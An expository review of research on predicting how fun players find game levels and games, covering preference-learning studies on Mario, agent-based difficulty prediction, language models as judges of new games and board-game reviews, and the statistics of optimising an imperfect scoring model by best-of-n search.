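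The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach, given how much people disagree. Suppose 90% of players find level A more fun than B, 70% find C more fun than D, and 55% find E more fun than F. A model that gives each level one score for all players does best by picking A, C and E, which matches an average of 72% of the answers. A model with 69% accuracy on these pairs would therefore have little room to improve.

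A model that also uses information about the player can be more accurate than one that always predicts the majority's answer, but the player's own inconsistency still limits its accuracy. If each of her answers matches her settled opinion with probability q, two answers to the same question agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If players repeat their answers 82% of the time, q is 0.9, and no model can get more than 90% right. Researchers can estimate these limits only by giving the same pair to many people, and to the same person twice.

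Leaving out close pairs also raises measured accuracy. A model that is right on 80% of sixty clear pairs and 55% of forty close ones is 70% accurate overall, or 80% if the researchers remove the close pairs. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes a study of twenty players of *The Division 2* that excluded every ten-second window with engagement near the player's session average and sorted the rest into high and low. Removing near-ties is reasonable when they have no right answer. But the last choices in a search are between levels with nearly equal scores, and accuracy measured on clear cases overstates how accurate the model is on those choices.

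The average of many players' answers is easier to predict than one player's answer, because averaging cancels out individual quirks. A model can therefore rank levels well by their average rating while being wrong about many individuals. That may be enough for a studio that releases the same level to everyone, but not for one that adapts levels to each player.

### The Super Mario studies

Pedersen, Togelius and Yannakakis set the pattern in 2009 with *Modeling Player Experience in Super Mario Bros*. They had 120 people play *Infinite Mario Bros*, a free clone of Nintendo's platform game, over the internet. They varied the number, width and spacing of the gaps, and whether the level changed direction partway. Setting each property to high or low gave sixteen variants, all with the same numbers of coins and enemies. Each person played two variants in both orders and compared them after each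 pair. The 480 sessions gave 240 comparisons, but many players answered "both equally" or "neither", which left 161 usable comparisons for fun, 189 for challenge and 151 for frustration.

The model was a single artificial neuron, a weighted sum passed through a logistic curve. Pedersen and colleagues fitted the weights by evolution instead of using the logistic loss described above. They started with random sets of weights, kept those that best reproduced the players' orderings, and varied them over many generations. A separate procedure searched forty features for a small subset that predicted well.

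The resulting model predicted frustration with 88.66% accuracy from four features: the time the player spent standing still, the share of the session spent on the last life, the share of deaths caused by gaps, and a measure of how hard the jumps were. The model for challenge used five features and reached 77.77%. The best model for predicting fun reached 69.18%, using the time spent moving left, the share of kills made by stomping, and how much of the level ran leftwards. Pedersen and colleagues concede that they should have measured movement towards the end of the level instead of leftward movement.

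There are several reasons to discount these figures a little. The researchers chose features by their accuracy on the same folds used to report the results, which favours features that did well by luck. They split the data at random and do not say whether they kept each player's two answers about the same variants together. All sixteen variants could appear in both training and testing, so the test involved no new content. The samples were also small. An accuracy of 69% on 161 independent pairs has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points.

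The same group soon trained larger networks on the same sessions, and then collected more data. *Towards Automatic Personalized Content Generation for Platform Games* (Shaker, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2010) used 1,308 sessions from 327 players. *Crowd-Sourcing the Aesthetics of Platform Games* (Shaker, Yannakakis and Togelius) used forty levels, each about a third as long as before, that varied in six properties, including the number and placement of enemies. Players reported on engagement instead of fun. Forty levels make 780 pairs, and 780 players compared one pair each, so the model was always tested on new players but not on new levels.

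| Model | Sessions | Fun (engagement in the last row) | Challenge | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron, 2009 | 480 | 69.18% | 77.77% | 88.66% |
| Larger networks, same sessions | 480 | 74.21% | 79.37% | 91.33% |
| Larger networks, more players, 2010 | 1,308 | 69.66% | 74.66% | 89.33% |
| Crowdsourced, simple counts and times | 1,560 | 73.50% | 79.10% | 83.00% |

Accuracy did not improve steadily with more data. The larger networks gained five points of accuracy in predicting fun, then lost them on the bigger dataset, which suggests the gain was mostly chance or overfitting (learning chance patterns in the training data).

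The crowdsourced study also reports a much higher accuracy for engagement, 83.8%, from a model that used the six level properties and short patterns in the player's actions, sampled every quarter of a second. Without the level properties, the model's accuracy was only 66.85%. Adding them to the study's other models never raised accuracy by more than seven points and often lowered it. Shaker and colleagues don't explain the seventeen-point gain, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

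All the models in the table use gameplay features, so they can predict how a player felt about a session only after observing it. *Feature Analysis for Modeling Game Content Quality*, by Shaker, Yannakakis and Togelius, is a better guide for a generator because it predicts engagement from the level alone. It used 485 clear comparisons from the crowdsourced data as it came in. The six level properties predicted 63.16% of these correctly, and the best combination of those properties with sequences of items and enemies predicted 65.72%. That is clearly better than guessing, but the model still gets about one comparison in three wrong. It is unknown how much of that error comes from the model, because each pairing was given to a single player and the data therefore can't show how far players disagree.

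In the crowdsourced study, Shaker and colleagues got the most informative result in the series by testing the 2010 models on the new comparisons and the new models on the old comparisons.

| Quality | 2010 model on new data | New model on 2010 data |
|---|---|---|
| Fun or engagement | 58.98% | 57.33% |
| Challenge | 67.25% | 45.36% |
| Frustration | 40.68% | 58.18% |

The frustration model that was right 89% of the time on its own data did worse than guessing on new levels of the same game. The question about frustration had not changed, though the change from "fun" to "engagement" might explain some of the drop in the first row. Shaker and colleagues conclude that long sessions are better for predicting frustration and short ones for predicting challenge. It seems at least as likely that each model had learned what frustration looks like in one set of levels. For instance, the 2010 model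 treats a long completion time as a sign of frustration, which may mean little when every level is short. A generator could easily change the levels as much as these researchers did.

### Why fun may be harder to predict than frustration

In a platform game, the log usually records the cause of a player's frustration. In the 2009 data, finishing the level had a correlation of −0.83 with frustration, on a scale from −1 to 1. The strongest correlation with fun was 0.35, for kicking turtle shells. Pedersen and colleagues found 28 features significantly related to frustration and only seven related to fun. A model can therefore predict frustration well based largely on whether the player lost.

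Difficulty also affects fun in two directions. Players tended to find the more challenging level more fun (0.35) but also more frustrating (0.46), and the more frustrating level was usually less fun (−0.28). A wider gap might therefore improve a level for one player and spoil it for another. A single neuron can't represent this, because its weight for gap width always has the same sign. Larger networks can, though they no longer predicted fun better than a single neuron on the larger dataset.

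The difficulty may come partly from what the researchers varied, since a model can't learn how coins affect fun if every level has fifteen of them. None of the four level properties in the first study correlated linearly with fun to a significant degree. The crowdsourced study varied enemies and boxes as well, and ten of the twelve patterns in the placement of enemies and items correlated significantly with engagement.

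Unreliable answers seem a weaker explanation. More players gave a clear answer about fun than about frustration in the first study, and the adults in Yannakakis and Hallam's comparison of methods were more consistent about fun than about anxiety. Players can still disagree with one another about what is fun even if each answers consistently, which would limit the accuracy of any single model used for all of them.

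### Motivation and arousal

Researchers later applied preference learning to commercial games and to continuous traces. For *The Division*, Melhart and colleagues described each player by 30 features, such as hours played and missions completed, and trained a model to predict which of two players had reported more competence, autonomy, relatedness or presence. Removing incomplete records and outliers left 298 players. The researchers divided these players into folds before pairing them, so the model was tested only on players it had not been trained on. Average accuracy was about 80%. With only four broad play styles as input, accuracy was 57%.

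Melhart and colleagues also write that their best models reach "near certainty", with accuracies of 92% to 94%, but these figures come from the best single fold for each quality. A fold holds about thirty players, so some folds will score very high by luck, and the average across folds is the better measure. Each fold has 40,000 or more training pairs, but they all come from fewer than 300 people, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Playing time also separated the most motivated players from the least motivated, so predicting that whoever has played more is more motivated would be a more demanding baseline than 50%.

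The arousal models come closer to a general tool. In *Towards General Models of Player Experience*, Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021) used the AGAIN dataset of arousal traces, which after cleaning covered 122 players and 995 two-minute sessions of nine games. They cut each session into three-second windows and predicted whether arousal in a window was above or below its average so far in that session. For each comparison, they subtracted one side's features from the other's and trained an ordinary classifier on the differences to predict which side had higher arousal. They included each comparison in both directions, so random guessing would be right exactly 50% of the time.

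They always tested the models on new players. In the harder condition they also tested on a new game, training on two games of a genre and testing on the third. Average accuracy was 70% for racing games, 83% for shooters and 73% for platformers, and it was the same whether or not the model had seen the game before. Thirteen general features, such as the number of key presses and the number of visible opponents, carried over better than genre-specific details. This looks like progress over the Mario models, which failed to carry over between two sets of levels.

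Much of this accuracy depends on elapsed time, however. The two most important features in every genre were the time since the session began and the player's score, which also tends to rise with time. These short arcade games get more intense as they go on, and reported arousal rises too. Melhart and colleagues acknowledge that the task is "relatively easy" and doubt that the results would hold for long commercial games. A better baseline would be to predict that arousal always rises. A model that mostly tracks time is of little use to a generator, because time passes at the same rate in every level.

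### Level measures that failed to predict enjoyment

*Solution Path Heuristics for Predicting Difficulty and Enjoyment Ratings* (Biemer and Cooper, 2024) reports a failed attempt to predict enjoyment from measures of the level. Of 150 people recruited online, 143 played *DungeonGrams*, a small game in the style of *Rogue* in which the player must touch every switch and reach a portal while avoiding enemies. Players rated the difficulty and enjoyment of each level from 1 to 7. There were 190 levels, not counting the tutorial, and each had about five players on average.

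They computed eleven measures of each level. Some were simple counts, such as the share of tiles holding food. Others came from a search program that found one path through the full level, one with the enemies removed, and one with both enemies and switches removed. If removing the enemies changes the path a lot, the enemies probably matter to how the level plays. One measure compared the lengths of two of these paths, another was the share of squares they had in common, and a third added up how close the path came to enemies.

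Biemer and Cooper tried all 2,047 combinations of these measures in a linear model, chose the best by cross-validation, and tested it on held-out levels. For difficulty, the model's median error was 0.98 points, against 1.13 for always predicting the average. For enjoyment, it was 0.89 points, against 0.84 for the average. The model's largest error for enjoyment was also higher, at 2.3 points against 1.7. They nevertheless write that closeness to enemies is the only measure needed to predict enjoyment, which is hard to reconcile with the model having larger errors than the average.

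The test set held only about 38 levels, so the measures may not have made predictions worse, but there was no sign that they helped. Enjoyment ratings may have varied too little for the measures to improve on guessing the average, since the median rating was 6 out of 7 even though players won only 18% of their attempts. The ratings were also a noisy target, with only five per level, and a linear model would miss the mixed effects of difficulty seen in the Mario data.

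Biemer and Cooper report that players agreed with each other more about enjoyment (87.2%) than about difficulty (73.4%). For each level, the researchers ignored neutral ratings and calculated the share of the rest that fell on the more popular side of the scale. If 87% of all ratings are positive, this measure will be at least 87% even if players don't agree about which levels are better. The enjoyment figure therefore doesn't show that the noise ceiling is high. A useful ceiling would be based on how much players agree about the order of the levels.

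The failure also occurred with *Mario* levels. Biemer and Cooper recount that Mariño and colleagues (2015) had people rate levels on a seven-point scale and compared the ratings with four standard measures: linearity, leniency (roughly, how forgiving the level is), density, and how much levels differ when compressed as data. None accurately predicted enjoyment, and the measures could be misleading about difficulty. Mariño and colleagues concluded that such measures can't replace a well-designed study with players. Researchers often use these measures to compare level generators, but a good score is not evidence that a generator makes enjoyable levels.

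Difficulty is not a reliable substitute for players' reports of enjoyment, because the relationship between the two varies from game to game. Reis and colleagues found a high positive correlation between difficulty and enjoyment in platform levels. In *DungeonGrams* the correlation was slightly negative, between −0.08 and −0.19 depending on the method.

### Agents that play in place of people

A model that needs gameplay features can still score an unplayed level if a software agent plays it first. Some researchers train agents to imitate people's recorded moves, which takes a lot of human data. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the agent improves by trial and error. Roohi and colleagues used reinforcement learning in *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players* (2020) and refined their approach a year later. Their agents learned without human examples, but the researchers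 still needed human players' results to fit the mapping from the agents' performance to people's.

The human data came from 95,266 players on the first 168 levels of *Angry Birds Dream Blast*, a free mobile puzzle game. The researchers predicted each level's pass rate, based on how many attempts players needed, and its churn rate, the share of players who tried the level and then didn't play again for at least seven days. They trained an agent on each level, recorded how often it passed and how many moves it had left, and fitted a regression to predict the human pass rates from those numbers.

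They then simulated a population of players with different levels of skill, persistence and proneness to boredom. A simulated player passes a level if her skill is high enough for its difficulty. If she fails, she may quit, with a probability that depends on her persistence, and anyone may quit from boredom. The remaining players go on to the next level. Unlike a level-by-level regression, the simulation accounts for the fact that the people who reach level 150 are the ones who didn't give up earlier.

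The later paper, *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players* (Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2021), added to the agent a search that looks several moves ahead. The original agent had almost never passed the five hardest levels, so its results could not show which of them was hardest. The improved agent passed them in 15% to 60% of attempts. The researchers also found that the number of moves the agent had left predicted human pass rates better when they averaged only its best runs. On levels held out of the fitting, these changes together reduced the typical error in the predicted pass rate from about 14 percentage points to 12. The typical error in the predicted churn rate was about 0.9 points with the simulated population and 1.2 without it.

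Churn rates for a single level are usually small, so an error of 0.9 points may not be small in comparison. Roohi and colleagues do not give the error from predicting the average churn rate for every level, so it's hard to tell how much the model adds. Sampling noise is not a problem here, since averages over thousands of players are very stable, unlike averages over five. The larger limitation is that Roohi and colleagues use churn to represent engagement, but churn has many causes. The model also predicts a rate for each level, not who will quit or how anyone felt.

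Recent agents can play a wider range of games. *PuzzleJAX* (2025) includes a preliminary study comparing people's solutions to puzzle games with the shortest solutions a search program found. The lengths of the two varied between games in broadly the same way. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) tested three agents that look at the screen and use clicks and key presses, as a person would. All three cleared most of the levels in twenty browser games, and three human players passed 83% within five attempts. These results show that the agents can get through the games, but not that they struggle where people do. If an agent passes every level or none, its results can't be used to work out which levels are harder.

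Language models can now both play a game and judge the experience of playing it. *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* (2025) uses them to label rises and falls in engagement from gameplay video. In *PREFER*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fit a linear model that predicts an overall rating of a card game from scores for qualities such as mastery and challenge, adapted from the PXI and CORGIS questionnaires. They check its predictions on games left out of the fitting, which is the right test for new content. However, both the scores and the overall ratings come from language models acting as five types of player, so even perfect accuracy would show only that the linear model can predict one set of language-model ratings from another.

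## Language models as judges of fun

The models in the previous section learned from people who had played the game or one much like it. A new game has no such players yet. A language model might still predict how much people would enjoy it, because its training text includes many reviews, arguments and design guides that describe what playing games is like. It can also infer some consequences of the new rules, such as that whoever moves first always wins.

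Other people's opinions give a language model little help with a game unlike any they have written about. Reasoning helps only if the model predicts the consequences correctly and weighs them as players would. The cleanest tests therefore use games that nobody has reviewed.

### Rating new games from their rules

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 121 two-player games, most of them new. As in tic-tac-toe, players take turns placing pieces on a grid. The games differ in board size, the length of the winning line and other rules. In some, only diagonal lines count. In others, the first player opens with two pieces, or whoever completes a line loses.

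More than 450 people judged the games from the written rules and an empty board, before playing them. About half rated how fun each game was, from 0 for the least fun game of this kind to 100 for the most, and could define fun however they wished. The rest estimated who would win and how likely a draw was. Each game received about 20 judgments on each question. The language models got almost the same instructions, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per game from each model. They compared each model's average ratings with people's using R², the share of the variation in people's averages that the model's ratings account for.

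Models that gave a number immediately were consistently poor at matching people's ratings of fun. Models that wrote out their reasoning first did better, but among these, newer and more capable models did not consistently match people's ratings better than older ones. Letting OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 reason for longer also made little difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Their successors may do better, but this pattern gives no reason to assume so.

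Answers to the other question suggest one reason a more capable model may not be a better judge. For 78 of the games, Collins and colleagues could estimate the result of perfect play and measure how closely each set of predictions matched it.

| Source of the predictions | R² with the result of perfect play |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 0.38 |
| o1 | 0.50 |
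| People | 0.62 |
| o3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 |

From GPT-4 to o3, the predictions of OpenAI's models moved closer to both perfect play and people's predictions. GPT-5's predictions moved even closer to perfect play but further from people's. For example, in otherwise ordinary tic-tac-toe where the first player opens with two pieces, GPT-5 predicted 1 on a scale where 1 is a certain win for the first player and 0 is an even game. People's average was 0.54. GPT-5 is right, but a studio that wants to know whether newcomers will find the game unfair needs people's predictions. Collins and colleagues also found it harder to make GPT-5 answer like a novice than to make o3 answer like an expert.

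Fun adds a further difficulty, since rating it requires a judgement about what makes a game fun. Collins and colleagues used o3 to label what the models' written answers mentioned, so the figures are approximate. Every model mentioned challenge and strategic depth in at least 95% of its answers. Mentions of balance between the players ranged from 48% of answers (Llama 3.1) to 86% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and mentions of the game's length ranged from 53% to 91%. The three reasoning models whose reasoning was visible compared the game with a familiar one in at least 93% of their answers about fun, but played through any moves in only 11% to 41%.

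Comparisons with familiar games can mislead. In one game, players had to get four in a row on a board with four rows and nine columns, and could use any empty square. In one answer, DeepSeek R1 compared it to Connect 4, where pieces drop down the columns and pile up, and marked it down partly because the columns were so short. The answer also cited simulations in which the first player won about 75% of the time, though the reasoning contains no such simulations. It rated the game 38, while people's average rating was 53.

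### Predicting fun from quick simulated matches

In a companion paper, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same games and human ratings to test a method without a language model. They propose that people judge an unfamiliar game by imagining a few quick matches between players who barely look ahead. They wrote a simulated player, the Intuitive Gamer, that works this way.

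On each turn the program scores every empty square by adding three terms. The first is 2 to the power of the length of the line that a piece there would make. The second is calculated the same way from the opponent's line that the piece would block, with a small deduction. The third is a bonus for being near the centre. The program then picks a square at random, with probability proportional to e raised to the score. In a four-in-a-row game, making a line of three scores 8 and making a line of two scores 4. If the squares are otherwise equal, the program is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to make the line of three as the line of two.

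From 120 simulated matches per game, the researchers computed three features:

- Balance is how close the results come to an even split of wins and losses with no draws.
- Reward for thinking is how often the Intuitive Gamer beats a player who moves at random.
- Length is the average number of moves, with a squared term so that a game can be too short or too long.

A linear regression on these features predicted people's average ratings of fun with an R² of 0.57. When fitted to half the games and tested on the other half, it had an R² of 0.62. Most language models did worse, with o1 a partial exception. Features taken directly from the rules, such as whether the board was square, also did worse, as did simulations with players that moved at random or searched about five moves deep.

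People's ratings of the games on a ten-by-ten board make it easier to see why simulation helps.

| Pieces in a row needed to win | Average rating of fun | People's estimate of the chance of a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8 | 0% |
| 3 | 39.2 | 10% |
| 4 | 70.2 | 50% |
| 5 | 66.2 | 50% |
| 6 | 51.8 | 70% |
| 10 | 26.1 | 90% |

These games differ only in how many in a row a player needs to win, and fun rises and then falls as that number grows. With two in a row the first player wins at once, and with ten almost nobody ever wins. Imagining a few matches reveals both problems, but a general belief that bigger boards are deeper does not. Removing balance also hurt the regression more than removing any other feature, which may partly explain why models that mention balance in only half their answers do poorly.

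The comparison is slightly unfair to the language models, because the regression learned from human ratings how much each feature matters, while the language models were given no ratings. Testing on held-out games rules out simple memorisation, but the regression had ratings of dozens of closely related games, which a studio with a new kind of game would not have. The scoring rule also applies only to games about making lines. Collins and colleagues suggest that language could supply short programs expressing similar rules for other games, which would combine the two methods.

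They describe 0.57 as approaching the limit set by disagreement between people. When they divided each game's raters into two random halves, the average ratings of the halves agreed with an R² of 0.60 for fun and 0.82 for the expected result. But 0.60 is too low to be the limit for a model, because both halves are noisy and a model's predictions need not be. With the standard correction for this, a perfect predictor of average opinion could reach about 0.87, so there is probably more left to explain about expected fun than the comparison with 0.60 suggests.

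### Expected fun and fun after play

All of these ratings record how much fun people expect a game to be. Someone who reads the rules for a minute and answers "70" hasn't played it, so a model that matches the ratings has learned to predict expectations. Those predictions could be what a publisher needs to market the game, but they are useful for designing it only if people's expectations resemble what they report after playing.

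Collins and colleagues paired up 302 people online to play 40 of the games and tic-tac-toe, one match of each game they were given. After each match, the researchers asked some pairs how fun the game was overall. Playing barely changed people's views of who would win, but it changed their ratings of fun more. People who had played also agreed less about fun, with a split-half R² of 0.49 across these 41 games, compared with 0.69 among people who had only read the rules.

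Balance and reward for thinking generally mattered less to the ratings after play, relative to the length of the game. One explanation is that players experience a game's length directly, while balance is hard to notice in a single match. Winners of lopsided games also tended to rate them somewhat higher, perhaps partly because each win paid a fifty-cent bonus. Because the ratings are noisy and follow only one match, the study is better evidence that expected and reported fun differ than of how they differ. A studio could learn more by having the same people rate a game before playing, after one match and after ten.

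Another group watched a video of one match per game, predicted some of the moves and then rated the game. Their ratings of fun had a split-half R² of just 0.07, and they rated tic-tac-toe 78 on average, whereas readers and players had both rated it near 50. Collins and colleagues suspect that the watchers made less effort, because the study did not make them wait before answering.

This matters for attempts to have language models annotate recorded play. Unlike a rulebook, a recording shows what happened to a player, including the dull stretches. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?*, the models' labels for rises and falls in engagement generally fell short of human annotations. Even a model that matched human viewers would have learned only how a session looks to someone watching it. Melhart and colleagues' arousal traces came from the players themselves, and an annotator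 meant to stand in for players should have to match traces of that kind.

### Predicting the reviews of published games

Reviews offer far more data than any laboratory study, and most reviewers have played the game. In *MeepleLM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a "virtual playtester" for board games. They collected 1,727 rulebooks and 1.8 million rated comments from online communities, and kept about 150,000 of the comments.

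They also grouped the reviews into five types of player. The System Purist wants balance and strategy, the Social Lubricator wants a lively party, and the Narrative Architect wants an immersive story. The Thrill Seeker enjoys high risks, and the Efficiency Essentialist dislikes games that feel like work. Ratings can differ sharply between types. Social Lubricators gave the party game *Unspeakable Words* an average of 6.9 out of 10, while System Purists gave it 2.9.

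For each review, a large model reconstructed a chain of reasoning from a rule in the rulebook, to what the rule caused during play, to how the reviewer felt about it. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to take a rulebook and a type of player and produce such a chain, followed by a rating and a review. The resulting model, MeepleLM, infers what play would be like from the rules and from what reviewers wrote about other games, without playing the game itself.

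Li and colleagues tested it on 207 games held out of this training. For each game they generated 100 reviews, using the five types in the same proportions as among the game's real reviewers. The table gives the average error in the ratings, the distance between the simulated and real distributions of ratings, and Kendall's τ, a measure of ranking that is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one.

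| Model | Rating error (points out of 10) | Distance between distributions | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeepleLM | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.43 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| MeepleLM without player types | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| MeepleLM without rulebooks | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

MeepleLM has the best score in every column, but some columns are much more useful for guiding a generator than others. The rating error is the least informative. Without the rulebook, MeepleLM lost all ability to rank games, but its rating error rose only from 0.66 to 0.70. Untrained Qwen3-8B, which also ranked games hardly better than chance, had a smaller error than GPT-5.1. A model can evidently keep this error low by predicting typical ratings. In the full collection, games' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.51 points,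 so always guessing the overall average would be off by only about 0.4 points if the averages follow a bell curve. That guess would probably do worse on the test games, which the researchers chose to cover the range from bad to good, but any claim that MeepleLM predicts ratings accurately needs a comparison with it.

Ranking is closer to what a generator needs. If there are no ties, MeepleLM's τ of 0.28 means that it put about 64% of pairs of games in the right order. GPT-5.1 ordered about 63% correctly with no special training on reviews. With 207 games, a τ has a standard error of nearly 0.05, so the study does not establish that MeepleLM ranks games better than GPT-5.1. An accuracy of 64% is also unimpressive for this target, since Shaker and colleagues' model got about the same from the features of Mario levels on the harder task of predicting single players' answers.

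The player types may also have helped more in this test than they would in practice. Removing them cut τ from 0.28 to 0.13. This may be partly because the types improve the reasoning, as Li and colleagues conclude. But the mix of types came from each game's real reviews, and the kind of people a game attracts could indicate how well they rated it. A designer with an unpublished game would have to guess the mix.

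In the user study, ten people each read reviews of six games, three they had played and three they had not, without knowing which reviews came from MeepleLM and which from GPT-5.1. They preferred MeepleLM's in 78% of comparisons for the familiar games and 74% for the unfamiliar ones, mostly finding them more authentic and less like marketing. This is decent evidence that the reviews are pleasant and useful to read. It doesn't establish that the reviews of unfamiliar games were accurate, because nobody played those games to check.

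### Experience, reputation and leaked answers

A review is a weaker record of experience than a questionnaire filled in straight after play. The reviewer chose the game, may have played it once or twenty times, and writes from memory, often after reading other reviews. A 9 for a famous game may partly reflect respect for its place in the hobby, and someone who paid a lot for a game has a reason to think well of it. Demanding games also get higher ratings than the public would give them, because few people who dislike long rulebooks finish one and post a rating.

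Li and colleagues made the reviews more useful for training but also less typical. They removed comments that were shorter than twenty words, discussed only the artwork, or didn't match the rating. A review like "great fun, play it every Christmas" would therefore be excluded. From the rest, they favoured reviews that explained how a rule had led to a feeling. The remaining ratings were 0.2 points lower on average. The model learned from people who analyse games, who may enjoy different things from people who only play them.

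The models may also have been trained on opinions about the test games. Li and colleagues kept these games out of their training set, but the underlying language models were trained on much of the internet, where people have discussed well-known board games for decades. A model that recognises a game can repeat its reputation without inferring anything from the rules. MeepleLM's ranking performance collapses without rulebooks, which shows that it uses the text it is given, but the names and components in a rulebook also identify the game.

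Li and colleagues removed 35 titles from 2024 and 2025 to check whether recent games affected the results, and found almost no change. But recent games make up about a sixth of the total, so the models could do badly on them without much effect on the overall figures. Scoring only games released after a model's training data ended would be more useful, because it would show how well the model judges games it can't have heard of. The tic-tac-toe variants mostly avoid the problem of prior exposure, so the language models' uneven results on them deserve more weight than the larger numbers from published games.

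### When the average is right and the disagreement is missing

Suppose everyone rates game A at 50 out of 100, while half the players rate game B at 90 and the other half at 10. A model that predicts 50 for both games gets both averages right. A studio that relied on it would not learn that B could delight half its customers, or that it should find out which half. Missing this split is a separate error from getting the average wrong, and fixing one may not fix the other.

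Both studies found that language models can miss how players' ratings vary. Collins and colleagues show a game whose ratings for fun fell into two clusters, which GPT-5 captured but most of the models missed. In MeepleLM's tests, GPT-5.1 ranked games about as well as the specially trained model, but its ratings bunched around the middle, and their distribution was more than four times as far from the real one as MeepleLM's. Sampling a model many times is not equivalent to asking many players, because the samples differ through randomness in choosing words rather than through differences in skill, patience and taste. Giving the model a type of player to imitate is meant to restore those differences, and the much closer match in MeepleLM's distributions suggests that training on real reviews from each type works for groups.

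A model can predict a group's overall response accurately and still predict individual responses poorly. If 60% of players like a game and a model assigns "likes it" to a random 60% of them, the group result is perfect, but the model would be right about only 52% of individuals (0.6² + 0.4²).

Researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents have the same problem. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. The prompt describes a person by traits such as age, education and personality, and the model answers as that person. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3 closely reproduced the political attitudes of American demographic groups, and they called the results "silicon samples". Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 play people with given personality profiles, and its answers did better than human data on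 several measures of questionnaire quality.

That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because questionnaires score well on such measures partly when answers to related items agree, and a character built from a profile can be more consistent than a person. Real players contradict themselves, and a model trained on more consistent answers would learn a population that is easier to please reliably. The survey also lists known faults in models' answers to psychological questions, including a bias towards socially desirable responses and trouble with reverse-worded items. The bias would be especially a problem in a simulated player, which needs to report when a level is boring.

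Li and colleagues conclude that simulated respondents are useful for generating hypotheses and exploring populations but cannot replace studies of real individuals. A studio following this advice would use them to choose which of its thousand levels to playtest.

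## How accurate a model must be before it is optimised

No accuracy figure is high enough on its own to make a model a safe target, because safety depends on how the model's errors are distributed, and especially on how common they are among its highest scores. Under favourable conditions, a search guided by a model that orders 78% of pairs correctly can keep finding better levels through thousands of candidates, but a model that orders 92% correctly can lead the search to levels worse than a random pick after only nineteen tries if conditions are unfavourable.

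### When more search always helps

The simplest search is best-of-n. The generator makes n levels at random, the model scores them, and the studio keeps the level with the highest score. Suppose that the scores and the levels' true values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, where "true value" means whatever the studio wants more of. The share of pairs that the model orders correctly is then

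accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

and the expected true value of the kept level, in standard deviations above the average level, is

gain = r × E(n)

E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for n = 10, 2.5 for n = 100 and 3.2 for n = 1,000. The second formula holds because a level whose score is s standard deviations above average has an expected true value r × s standard deviations above average.

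The 2009 *Mario* model of challenge was 77.77% accurate, which gives r = sin(0.2777π), or about 0.77. The table shows the gain for this accuracy and three others. The second row uses the accuracy of the model that predicted engagement from the *Mario* levels alone, and the last row uses the accuracy of the 2009 frustration model.

| Pairwise accuracy | r | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
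|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 65.72% | 0.47 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 77.77% | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 88.66% | 0.94 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The values in every row rise from left to right, so in this case any model better than chance is worth optimising, and more search never hurts on average. But the model's accuracy can matter more than the amount of search, since choosing from ten levels with the 77.77% model gains more than choosing from a thousand with the 60% model.

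The winning level's score will still overestimate its true value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when the score is the true value X plus independent normal noise Z, the share of the score's lead over the mean that is real is, on average, Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). If X has a variance of 1 and Z a variance of 0.7, the correlation r between score and true value is again about 0.77, and the real share is 59%. The best-scoring of 100 levels then has an average score 3.3 points above the mean and an average true value 1.9 points above it, so the studio still gets a better level, though the improvement is smaller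 than the model predicted.

These gains assume that the studio measured accuracy against the quantity it wants to optimise. The 77.77% is for predicting challenge, so the best of 100 levels would be 1.9 standard deviations more challenging than average, which players may not enjoy. The formula also assumes that the test pairs were a random sample of what the generator makes, but the *Mario* researchers left out pairs that players called equal, so the true r is probably a bit lower.

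The model must also stay accurate on the levels it is used to search. When Shaker and colleagues tested the 2010 frustration model on new *Mario* levels, it ordered 40.68% of pairs correctly, equivalent to an r of −0.29. By the same formula, a studio that used it to pick the least frustrating of 100 such levels would raise frustration by about 0.7 standard deviations. Finally, the joint normal shape must hold at the extremes, which is hard to check because ordinary data contain few extreme scores.

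### A more accurate model that fails sooner

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows what can happen when the shape is different. Gans uses it to analyse the training of language models, but the same numbers can describe a level generator with three kinds of output.

| Kind of level | Share of output | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
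| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Broken | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that broken levels have in abundance, which puts them just above the good ones. With best-of-n, the studio ends up with a mediocre level only if all n levels are mediocre, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. It ends up with a broken one if at least one of the n is broken, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Otherwise it gets a good one. The expected quality is therefore

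0.6 × 0.49ⁿ + 0.9 × (0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

and replacing the three qualities with the three scores gives the expected score.

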